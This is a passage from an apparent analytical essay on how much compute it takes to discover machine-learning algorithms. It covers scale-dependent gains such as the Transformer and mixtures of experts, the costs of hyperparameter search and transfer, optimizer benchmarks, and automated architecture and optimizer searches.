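They conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent innovations harder to discover as well as less useful, because such innovations can seem only modestly better in small runs and some might even do worse there. That could well be true of some methods, but the Transformer is a poor example. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and were enough to show both that the Transformer was better than the LSTM and that its lead grew with scale. If the fitted curves also hold below the tested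 range, the LSTM does better only in runs of less than about 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 can do in about a millisecond. A small experiment in 2017 could not have established how large the Transformer's advantage would become.

But a small advantage is easier to miss if the first version of a method is bad. Suppose someone's first Transformer wastes nine tenths of its compute. At 10^15 FLOP, its gain over the LSTM falls from 7.9× to 0.79×, so the idea looks like a failure. At the 2017 scale, the gain is still 7.7×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organization Forethought, similarly argues that with today's compute, even an awful Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

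### One switch that looks like years of progress

Because the gain grows with compute, a single discovery can look like a steady stream of them. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers once and never improves its algorithms again. Each year, someone calculates how much compute the Transformer saves compared with an LSTM run of that year's usual size. If the usual size grows 4.5× a year, roughly the historical rate for the largest models, the saving grows by

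$$4.5^{\,0.28} \approx 1.52$$

or 52% a year. After seven years it is about 19 times what it was at the switch. Compared with the company's own first Transformer, progress has been zero.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which the same series of models improves 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this effect to explain much of the apparent progress behind the estimate that required compute halves every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also acknowledges that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of such changes, and that most software progress may be due to better data.

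Forethought estimated the difference using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Algorithms became 21,400× more efficient between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155× more efficient with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of that smaller gain came from the Transformer. Holding compute fixed raises the time for efficiency to double from about 7 months to about 13, and it would be far longer without the switch to the Transformer. Part of the 3× yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues measured was therefore available only to people who kept training larger models, so a ten-GPU cluster would take longer to catch up with GPT-4 than the seven years this rate implies.

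A comparison made only at small scale has the reverse problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and datasets over a similar period. On what they call a naive reading, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. But small runs would understate any model change that helps more as compute grows.

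### A wrong recipe that looked right

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a series of smaller runs to work out a recipe for this choice. Under their recipe, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase in compute. People call this "Chinchilla scaling", after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

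Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the old recipe wasted. They take Kaplan's recommended model size $N_K$ and amount of text $D_K$ for a given amount of compute, use DeepMind's equation to predict the error $L$, and then work out the least compute, $C_{\min}$, that could have reached the same error:

$$M(C) = \frac{C}{C_{\min}\big(L(N_K(C),\,D_K(C))\big)}$$

Their formula gives these gains from changing the recipe:

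| Training compute with Kaplan's recipe | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

Anyone who compared the two recipes at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference. Byrnes suggests this is one reason the correction took two years, since the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and researchers found it soon after. The other reason is that the experiments take a lot of compute. To find the best balance at one level of compute, researchers have to train several models of different sizes, each on a different amount of text, then repeat the set at higher levels to see how the balance shifts. DeepMind trained more than 400 models for its study, some with over 16 billion parameters.

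The study may not have needed to be so large. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that traced Kaplan's error to details such as which parameters to count, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start, and whether to tune models of each size separately. These details distort the results of small models the most. Kaplan's group found the wrong trend partly because of how it ran its small experiments, and more careful small experiments might have shown the right one.

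### Sorting innovations by scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. Using published results, the paper estimates gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and about 5× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, and classes both as compute-dependent. It classes layer normalization and rotary position embeddings, with gains of about 1.7× each, as compute-independent. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

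Josephson and colleagues also ran their own tests on two reduced versions of GPT-2. They trained every version for the same number of steps and compared how quickly each reached the baseline's error. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Category | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
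| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The first two changes did harm in the small model and almost none in the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so by the study's own definition they look scale-dependent too. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the decline would continue. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, because sparse attention finished with a lower error than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given it a gain above 1.

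Josephson writes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The paper says more cautiously that researchers may often identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments, even though most of the benefit comes later. Its estimate for the Transformer supports the paper's claim. The smaller of the original translation models took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while the best earlier English–French system took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. One H100 at full speed could train the smaller Transformer in under an hour.

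Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment now considered small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but it is far more than most independent researchers have, and it may be enough to show which ideas will scale. Both positions allow that a company can find scale-dependent methods without testing each one at full size.

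### The disputed gain from mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many smaller networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a scale-independent gain of at most 2×, based on other people's studies. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent and put the gain at 7× to 11×, but didn't test it.

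In the first large study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, the largest with 200 billion total parameters. Adding experts helped at every size, but the benefit shrank as the underlying model grew.

However, they had trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that the decline came from fixing the amount of text and the size of the experts. A larger model needs more text, and their fits suggested that mixtures need longer training before they become competitive. They ran over 100 experiments in which the amount of text and the expert size could vary, with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. The gain over an ordinary Transformer was 20× at 10^20 FLOP and, by extrapolation, more than 40× at 10^25.

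*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a gain that grows with compute, though a smaller one. An equation fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP. The team then trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower error with about a seventh of the compute. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because the team predicted the gain before the large run.

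*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, the proportional saving would be about the same at every scale, so a small test would show it.

Even on Krajewski and colleagues' figures, the gain only doubles when compute rises 100,000-fold, so a test at 10^20 FLOP would already show half the gain expected at 10^25 FLOP. Clark and colleagues used much larger models and got the opposite trend because of a choice about training length, so in this case the design of the experiment mattered more than its size. Some details do depend on size, though. Tian and colleagues report that runs of up to 10^20 FLOP did best with 16.7% of the active experts made permanent, so that every token uses them, while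 larger runs did best with 8.3%.

### What careful small experiments can show

Lourie and colleagues make the strongest case for small experiments. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single GPU. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, the results followed no visible scaling law. When they tried 256, they got an accurate one. They argue that small models have a bad reputation mainly because researchers tune them too little.

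As a demonstration, Lourie and colleagues revisited where to put a Transformer's normalization layers. The original Transformer had them after each main operation, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before it. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer by training about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. They calculate that this took as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters 4.6 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, under 3% of the compute Byrnes expects for the final training run of a brain-like AGI.

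The researchers knew the accepted answer in advance, and one of their analyses contradicted it. If the fitted curves for the two designs could level off at different errors, the old design seemed to overtake the new one at sizes larger than those they tested. If both curves had to level off at the same error, the new design stayed ahead. Small runs can't measure where a curve levels off, so they are a good guide to somewhat larger models but not to much larger ones. The approach also works only when the training data stay the same.

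*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a successful prediction for a new method, in which the model grows larger during training. In runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, the growing models gained more from extra compute than ordinary ones. A run with eight times the compute of the largest of these performed only slightly better than predicted. Eight times is a short extrapolation for a company preparing a run of 10^26 FLOP. But for a method whose final run takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, an experiment of 8 × 10^20 FLOP is 4% of full size.

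### Reinforcement learning

All of these studies measure how well a model predicts text. Forethought calls the evidence on reinforcement learning "deeply uncertain", and nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. There are reasons to expect that gain to depend strongly on scale. A model learns by reinforcement only when it sometimes succeeds, so a small model that solves one problem in 10,000 needs about 10,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. Forethought also cites work in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones.

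An experiment to check this would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, after many other choices that could affect the result. Its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

This gap in the evidence matters for brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to learn without imitating text. If he is right, its development may resemble reinforcement learning more than the text prediction that the scaling studies cover.

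### Testing a method that trains on ten GPUs

If a method's final training run is small, testing it at full scale is cheap. A run of the size Byrnes expects would cost about $13,000, so a team could train the whole system instead of extrapolating from smaller experiments. But if researchers can recognize the right method only near full size, testing each candidate takes about as much compute as a final run. The table shows what it would take to test 1,000 candidates once each on ten H100s running at full speed.

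| Smallest useful test, as a share of the final run | Discovery ratio | Time on ten H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 2 days | $1,300 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 months | $130,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 6 years | $1.3 million |
| 100% | 1,000 | 63 years | $13 million |

AI companies don't publish how close to full size they test new methods. One outside observer, who admits to having no first-hand evidence, guesses that they usually prove a new training method with at least 1% of the final run's compute. If the same share applied to a brain-like method, ten H100s would be enough for the 1,000 tests. Full-size runs of the best 20 candidates would then raise the discovery ratio from 10 to 30, provided the small tests had not already eliminated the right one.

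The record of LLMs gives some reason to expect that small experiments would reveal a better method. Suppose the new method needs 1,000 times less compute than an LLM at full size, as Byrnes assumes, and its advantage grows with its own compute as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. With 1% of its full-size compute, the method would still have an advantage of about 170×. It would look no better than an LLM at that size only if its advantage grew nearly four times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

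Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have developed methods that favor large runs because compute was growing, and that under a long-term limit on compute they might find methods that make ever better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. If researchers do adapt in this way, the past dominance of scale-dependent innovations is weak evidence about what people with ten GPUs would find.

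But the calculation of a 170-fold advantage assumes that researchers can put both methods on the same curve. An early brain-like system might not predict text, and its score on simple tasks might be weak evidence of whether it could learn science. If it lacked a necessary part, a full-size run would also fail, without showing which part was missing.

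## What hyperparameter search costs and how far it can be cut

A calculation that gives each of 1,000 candidate methods a single run assumes that researchers already know how to set each one up, and usually they don't. A learning rate ten times too high may make training diverge, with errors growing instead of shrinking, while one ten times too low may make the model learn so slowly that the method looks worthless. If each candidate gets 64 runs with different settings, all at 1% of full size, the discovery ratio rises from 10 to 640, and the search takes ten H100s about 40 years instead of 8 months.

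A familiar method needs less tuning because other people have published settings that work. Someone training a Transformer can copy the learning rate from a similar model and try a few values around it. For a new method, nobody knows which settings matter, whether a setting's best value is near 0.1 or 0.0001, or how changing one setting affects the best value of another.

### From a thousand runs to less than one

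A grid search tries every combination of hyperparameter values. With $d$ hyperparameters and $k$ values for each, it takes $k^d$ runs. Five hyperparameters with four values each take $4^5 = 1{,}024$ runs, and a sixth raises the total to 4,096. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP per run, Byrnes's figure for a brain-like AGI, 1,024 runs would use as much compute as GPT-4's training.

Real systems can have many more settings than that. The developers of Falcon-H1, a language model that combines two kinds of layer, tuned 35 separate multipliers (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*). A grid with four values for each would take about 10^21 runs, so nobody tunes such a system by grid search.

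Random search draws combinations at random from the chosen ranges. If a fraction $q$ of all combinations is good enough, the chance that at least one of $m$ runs finds one is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

With 64 random runs, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of combinations is 96%, however many settings there are. Random search also wastes fewer runs on settings that don't matter. If only two of the five settings matter, the grid tests just 16 different combinations of those two, 64 times each. But a new method may work in only a tiny part of the range. If one combination in 1,000 works, researchers need about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

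Researchers can also change one setting at a time, keep the best value and move on to the next. With five settings and four values each, the first pass takes 16 runs and each later pass takes 15. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, repeated these passes until no change helped noticeably. This method can miss a good combination if two settings have to change together.

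Early stopping saves compute by abandoning weak runs. A team could train all 1,024 combinations for 1% of the full length, continue the best 100 to 10%, and finish only the best 10, using as much compute as 28 full runs. But this can discard a run that would have finished best. Wen and colleagues found that error curves can cross several times late in training, as the learning rate falls.

Tuning a smaller model saves the most compute, if its best settings also work for the large one. The table shows these methods applied to a brain-like final run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming ten H100s at full speed.

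| Search over five settings | Compute, in final runs | Time on ten H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,024 | 65 years | $13 million |
| 64 random runs | 64 | 4 years | $830,000 |
| One setting at a time, two passes | 31 | 2 years | $400,000 |
| Full grid with early stopping | 28 | 1.8 years | $370,000 |
| 64 random runs at 1% of full size | 0.64 | 15 days | $8,300 |

### What one project used

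Few teams publish a full record of their experiments. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Emma Strubell and two colleagues examined the logs from her earlier work on a model that analyzes the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, the project ran 123 small grid searches, totaling 4,789 jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

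Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, while the whole project took 239,942, about 2,000 times as much. Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting the finished model to a new dataset would take 24 jobs, so developing it took 200 times as many jobs as retuning it would. These figures come from a single project, whose logs don't separate tuning from other experiments. The project also used grid search, although other methods needed less compute. Strubell and colleagues recommend random search, or Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next combination of hyperparameters, but they note that language researchers rarely used either.

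Each GPU could do at most roughly 10^13 FLOP/s, so even with this high ratio the project used less than 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s could do 10^22 FLOP in about ten days.

### A million GPU-hours for two settings

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tuned on a scale that no single model of this size would justify, because they wanted a formula that other developers could use. They trained 3,700 language models to find the best learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. Their result, called the Step Law, is

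$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which they had left out when fitting the formula, they also trained 120 versions with different settings. The formula's choice came within 0.09% of the lowest error. Those 120 runs alone used 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, almost four times Byrnes's figure for a brain-like final run.

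The whole study used nearly 1 million H800 GPU-hours and about 100 trillion tokens. Most of the models had between 0.2 and 1.1 billion parameters, so the $6ND$ approximation gives a total of about 1.3 to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 200 to 1,000 times the largest run of an ordinary Transformer in the study, but 4% to 21% of DeepSeek-V3's final run, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Measured in GPU-hours, the study's share of that run is higher, at 36%, because small models use the chips much less efficiently.

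The formula worked almost as well for mixtures of experts and for text with much more code, so other developers can skip much of this search. Li and colleagues also found that the error changes little near the best settings, and several older formulas came within 1% of the lowest error. A developer of ordinary language models may therefore need very few tuning runs. But the study covered only two settings of a well-understood kind of model, and it still used 6 to 32 times as much compute as Byrnes's final run.

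### Copying settings from a small model

Hyperparameter transfer means finding good settings on a small model and using them on a large one. It often fails with ordinary settings because the best learning rate depends on the width $n$, the number of units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals $h_j$ from the $n$ units before it. If training changes the weights $W_{ij}$ on those signals in a coordinated way, the change in the sum grows with the width:

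$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\,h_j \;\propto\; \eta\,n$$

A step that suits a narrow network is then too large for a wide one. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. With the usual optimizers for language models, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the factor by which the width grows, so going from 256 units to 4,096 divides it by 16. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate stays the same. μP also changes the starting weights of the last layer and how attention is scaled.

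Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, used it to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They ran a random search on a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The tuned model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter model and roughly matched one twice as large. Some of this gain may have come from two other differences between the tuned model and the one they retrained for comparison. They mistakenly gave the retrained model a different form of attention, and they used more precise arithmetic for the tuned model because its training kept diverging.

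For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, the search covered 256 hyperparameter combinations on a model with 13 million parameters and took as much compute as training BERT-large once. Tuning therefore took the compute of 0.07 final runs in the earlier case and 1 for BERT-large, compared with dozens of full-size runs in a conventional search.

The small model can't be too small. Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked for Transformers with a width of at least 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Transfer didn't work for settings that stop a model from memorizing its data, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. The best spread of the starting weights also changed with the number of layers.

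### Where the rule has failed

Work since 2025 shows that μP can fail on longer runs and that its success doesn't confirm the theory behind it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, needed a form of weight decay that doesn't shrink with the learning rate. The usual form multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which μP lowers in wide models. This weakens the decay, and the best learning rate then shifts.

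Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the standard setup. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the embedding layer a high enough learning rate, and the standard setup with that one change transferred about as well as μP. The theory assumes few training steps relative to the width and a fixed amount of data, and developers violate both assumptions. When the amount of data grew with the model, weight decay made transfer more sensitive to small errors in the learning rate.

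*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested μP at a larger scale, on mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, a learning rate from a formula fitted to smaller runs did better than settings transferred with μP. After a further 100 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the formula and 42.2% with μP. Small-scale tuning still worked, but this version of μP didn't give the best result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer designs have removed part of the problem μP was meant to solve. When they left out one recent normalization step, training became unstable again.

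For ten times as much data, the Step Law doubles the learning rate, while Zhou and colleagues' own formula cuts it by more than half. This may be because the two teams used different learning-rate schedules, and one let the batch size change while the other fixed it. Either formula could give the wrong learning rate if used with the other team's setup.

### Optimizers that looked twice as fast

Bad tuning can also make a method look better than it is. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's measured errors into changes to its weights. Most developers of language models use AdamW, and papers on newer optimizers often claimed that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends.

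The study first tuned its baseline, AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had used AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore have shown a twofold gain without being any better. Against the tuned baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the alternatives no longer did better on tests of the finished model. A fitted curve predicted that Muon, the best optimizer in many of the smaller tests, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Small experiments therefore made the new optimizers look better than they were at larger sizes, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

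Comparing optimizers at identical settings can be unfair because their best settings differ. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Doubling Soap's learning rate was enough to erase its lead over a rival. Sophia's claimed twofold gain came from a comparison in which AdamW's learning rate was properly tuned, but the software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With proper shuffling, Sophia showed no significant gain on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

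Another group's study from about the same time ranked some optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that study's smaller batches, which suited its smaller machines, and partly to less thorough tuning. A team's hardware can thus affect which optimizer appears best. Some developers have adopted a newer optimizer despite the modest measured gains. For example, Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

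### False discoveries and missed ones

The effect of uneven tuning is easy to calculate. If $g$ is the true compute-equivalent gain of a new method, and $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are the fractions of their best efficiency that the two methods reach in an experiment, the measured gain is

$$g_{\text{measured}} = g\,\frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}}$$

If the new method is no better than the old one, but the old one is tuned to only half its best efficiency, the new method will appear twice as efficient. If the new method is really 1.4 times as efficient but is tuned to only half its own best, it will appear 0.7 times as efficient, and the researchers will probably drop it.

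Published papers reveal only the first kind of error, because people retest a false discovery, as Wen and colleagues did, but nobody checks an idea that its inventor abandoned after a week of poor results. The second kind may be more common for unfamiliar methods, because their first hyperparameters are guesses, while other people have spent years tuning the old method.

A method with a very large advantage would still come out ahead if its settings wasted compute, just as a badly built Transformer would still beat an LSTM at today's scale. But bad settings can stop a method from learning at all. In Yang and colleagues' translation experiments, copying settings from a small model without μP made training diverge. If a new method failed this way, a researcher couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or only the settings were.

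### Transfer rules for a new kind of network

Hyperparameter transfer greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning, but researchers also have to discover and test the transfer rules. Rigorously establishing when μP will work is still hard, even for Transformers, according to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025). A new learning algorithm may need a different rule.

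Seo and colleagues tried this with networks that combine Transformer layers and state-space layers, which process text through a compact running memory. With AdamW, the original μP worked up to more than 1 billion parameters. A rule derived specifically for state-space models did worse. Its best learning rate shifted with width, and its error was 5% to 8% higher. With Muon, transfer failed, though Muon's own recommended scaling may have been the cause. Every version failed a standard diagnostic for μP, including the one that worked, so the diagnostic couldn't predict these results.

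Transfer rules also exist for some methods closer to the brain. *μPC* (2025) adapts μP to predictive coding, a learning algorithm with a second learning rate for the activity of the network's units. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), both learning rates transferred from networks with 8 layers to networks with 128, though the task was only to recognize handwritten digits. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) derives rules for networks that store and retrieve patterns, and predicts that transfer will fail when too few of the stored patterns contribute to the output.

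The compute needed to find a rule varies widely. Seo and colleagues, who had existing rules to test, used about 5,500 GPU-hours for more than 4,500 configurations, including failed jobs. Ten GPUs could do that in 23 days. Li and colleagues had no theory to guide them and fitted a rule to thousands of runs, which took a million GPU-hours, or 11 years on ten GPUs.

A team with a new learning algorithm and no theory of how its settings scale would be closer to the second case. But if its final run took only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the team could tune at full size and wouldn't need a transfer rule. Sixty-four such runs would take four years on ten H100s, or five months on a hundred.

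## Searches for algorithms run by software and AI agents

Few research projects leave logs as complete as Strubell's. When a program chooses the experiments, it can log each one automatically, so anyone with the log can add up the discovery compute without guessing how much the failed experiments used. Programs have searched this way for network designs and for the rules that adjust a network's weights, and AI agents now search for whole training setups. Published totals still omit some compute, mainly from the experiments people ran to work out how to search.

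### Neural architecture search

A program for neural architecture search proposes designs for a neural network, trains a network with each design and uses the scores to propose better ones. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) drew wide attention to the idea with a search that ran on 800 GPUs at once. In that search, a small network called the controller wrote each design layer by layer. The software trained the design for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, then adjusted the controller to make designs like the accurate ones more likely.

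The controller tried 12,800 designs. The best resulting network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best earlier network of a similar type, and was 1.05 times as fast. Another network designed by people misclassified 3.46%.

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks. In 28 days at full speed, the 800 GPUs could do about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take ten H100s about ten days. If the final run took 300 passes through the data, a common number for CIFAR-10, and each pass needed as much compute as in the search, the 12,800 shorter runs used about 2,100 times as much compute as the final one. The true discovery ratio was probably lower, because the search began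 with six-layer networks and the final network had 39 layers.

Searches that used much less compute soon followed. *AutoML* (2019), another survey, describes MetaQNN, which ran on ten GPUs for ten days. Zoph and his new colleagues used 500 faster GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. They searched on CIFAR-10 for a single building block, then stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. That network classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, and used 28% less computation per image.

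Weight sharing then reduced the search to a few GPU-days or less. Earlier programs trained thousands of candidates separately, each from random weights, and discarded the weights afterwards. A method called ENAS instead trains one large network, the supernet, that contains all the candidates as overlapping parts. To test a candidate, the program switches on only that candidate's parts and uses their existing weights. This makes the ranking less reliable, because a candidate that does badly with shared weights can do well when trained on its own.

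These programs chose among parts that people had already selected. In the 2017 search, people fixed the overall layout of the network and picked 13 operations that were common in published designs. When Zoph and colleagues replaced their controller with random choices, the results were only slightly worse. Critics later said that weight-sharing methods, too, often barely beat random search. The search spaces were also narrow. *You Only Search Once* (2018) points out that in DARTS, a popular weight-sharing method, every operation had exactly two inputs and every block had a fixed number of nodes.

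The fall from 22,400 GPU-days to a few therefore applies only to the last stage of discovery, because people had already spent years on experiments that established which operations were worth listing. Nobody has such a list for a brain-like method, though neuroscience might be able to supply one.

### An optimizer found by evolution

Random search fails in a more open space. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues looked for a new optimizer among short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They tried more than 2 million random programs on a test task that needed little compute, and the best was still far worse than AdamW.

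Evolutionary search worked better. It started from 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round, the software took the better of two randomly chosen programs, copied it with one small change, such as a new line or a different constant, and discarded the oldest program. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The software had to run only about a tenth of them, because it could recognize most of the rest as equivalent to programs it had already tested. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, a Google AI chip.

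The result was Lion, which fits on two lines:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ the gradient (how the error changes as the weight increases), $m$ a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Because Lion uses only the sign of the average, the first term moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average for each weight instead of two.

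Chen and colleagues say the search took about 3,000 TPU-days, which is 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilization. The largest language model they trained from scratch with Lion had 7.5 billion parameters. Training it on 300 billion tokens took 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, so the discovery ratio for that run is about 0.26. But one of their graphs summarizes 50 searches. At 300 TPU-days each, these would take 15,000 TPU-days and raise the ratio to 1.3.

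The 3,000 TPU-days also seem to leave out the tests on larger tasks, which were essential. In many searches, programs kept improving on the small task while getting worse on one about 500 times as large. In half of the 50 searches, this began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs at ten times the original task size, then tested the survivors at 100 times the original size. A single test at 500 times the original size could take a week on one chip.

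The gains varied a lot. Lion cut the compute for training one kind of image classifier by up to 5× and for an image generator by 2.3×. It did not change the prediction error of the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, although the model's average score on 21 language-understanding tasks rose from 61.3 to 61.7. Wen and colleagues later compared Lion with a well-tuned AdamW and also found only modest gains. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful checks across model sizes.

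Lion is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's remark that blind search has done little more than set a few hyperparameters. Google adopted Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search ads. But the search started from AdamW, which people had invented, and people simplified the winning program by hand, removing several functions that did nothing useful. A search for a brain-like method would need a different starting point, and the failed random search suggests how much a good one helps.

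*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a newer optimizer search by a team of AI agents. It notes that searches over unrestricted code produce many invalid programs, while narrow searches find only variants of known mechanisms. As a compromise, the agents work in a restricted programming language.

### Learning how to reinforce

Early searches for reinforcement-learning rules could run without GPUs. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that found good rules in about three days, after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. Its training tasks were simple enough to run on CPUs, and its first candidates included rules that people had designed.

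*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a much larger effort from Google DeepMind. DiscoRL represents the learning rule as a neural network, called the meta-network, instead of a short program. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. Hundreds of agents use it to learn different games in parallel. The software then calculates how each change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts the meta-network accordingly and repeats the process.

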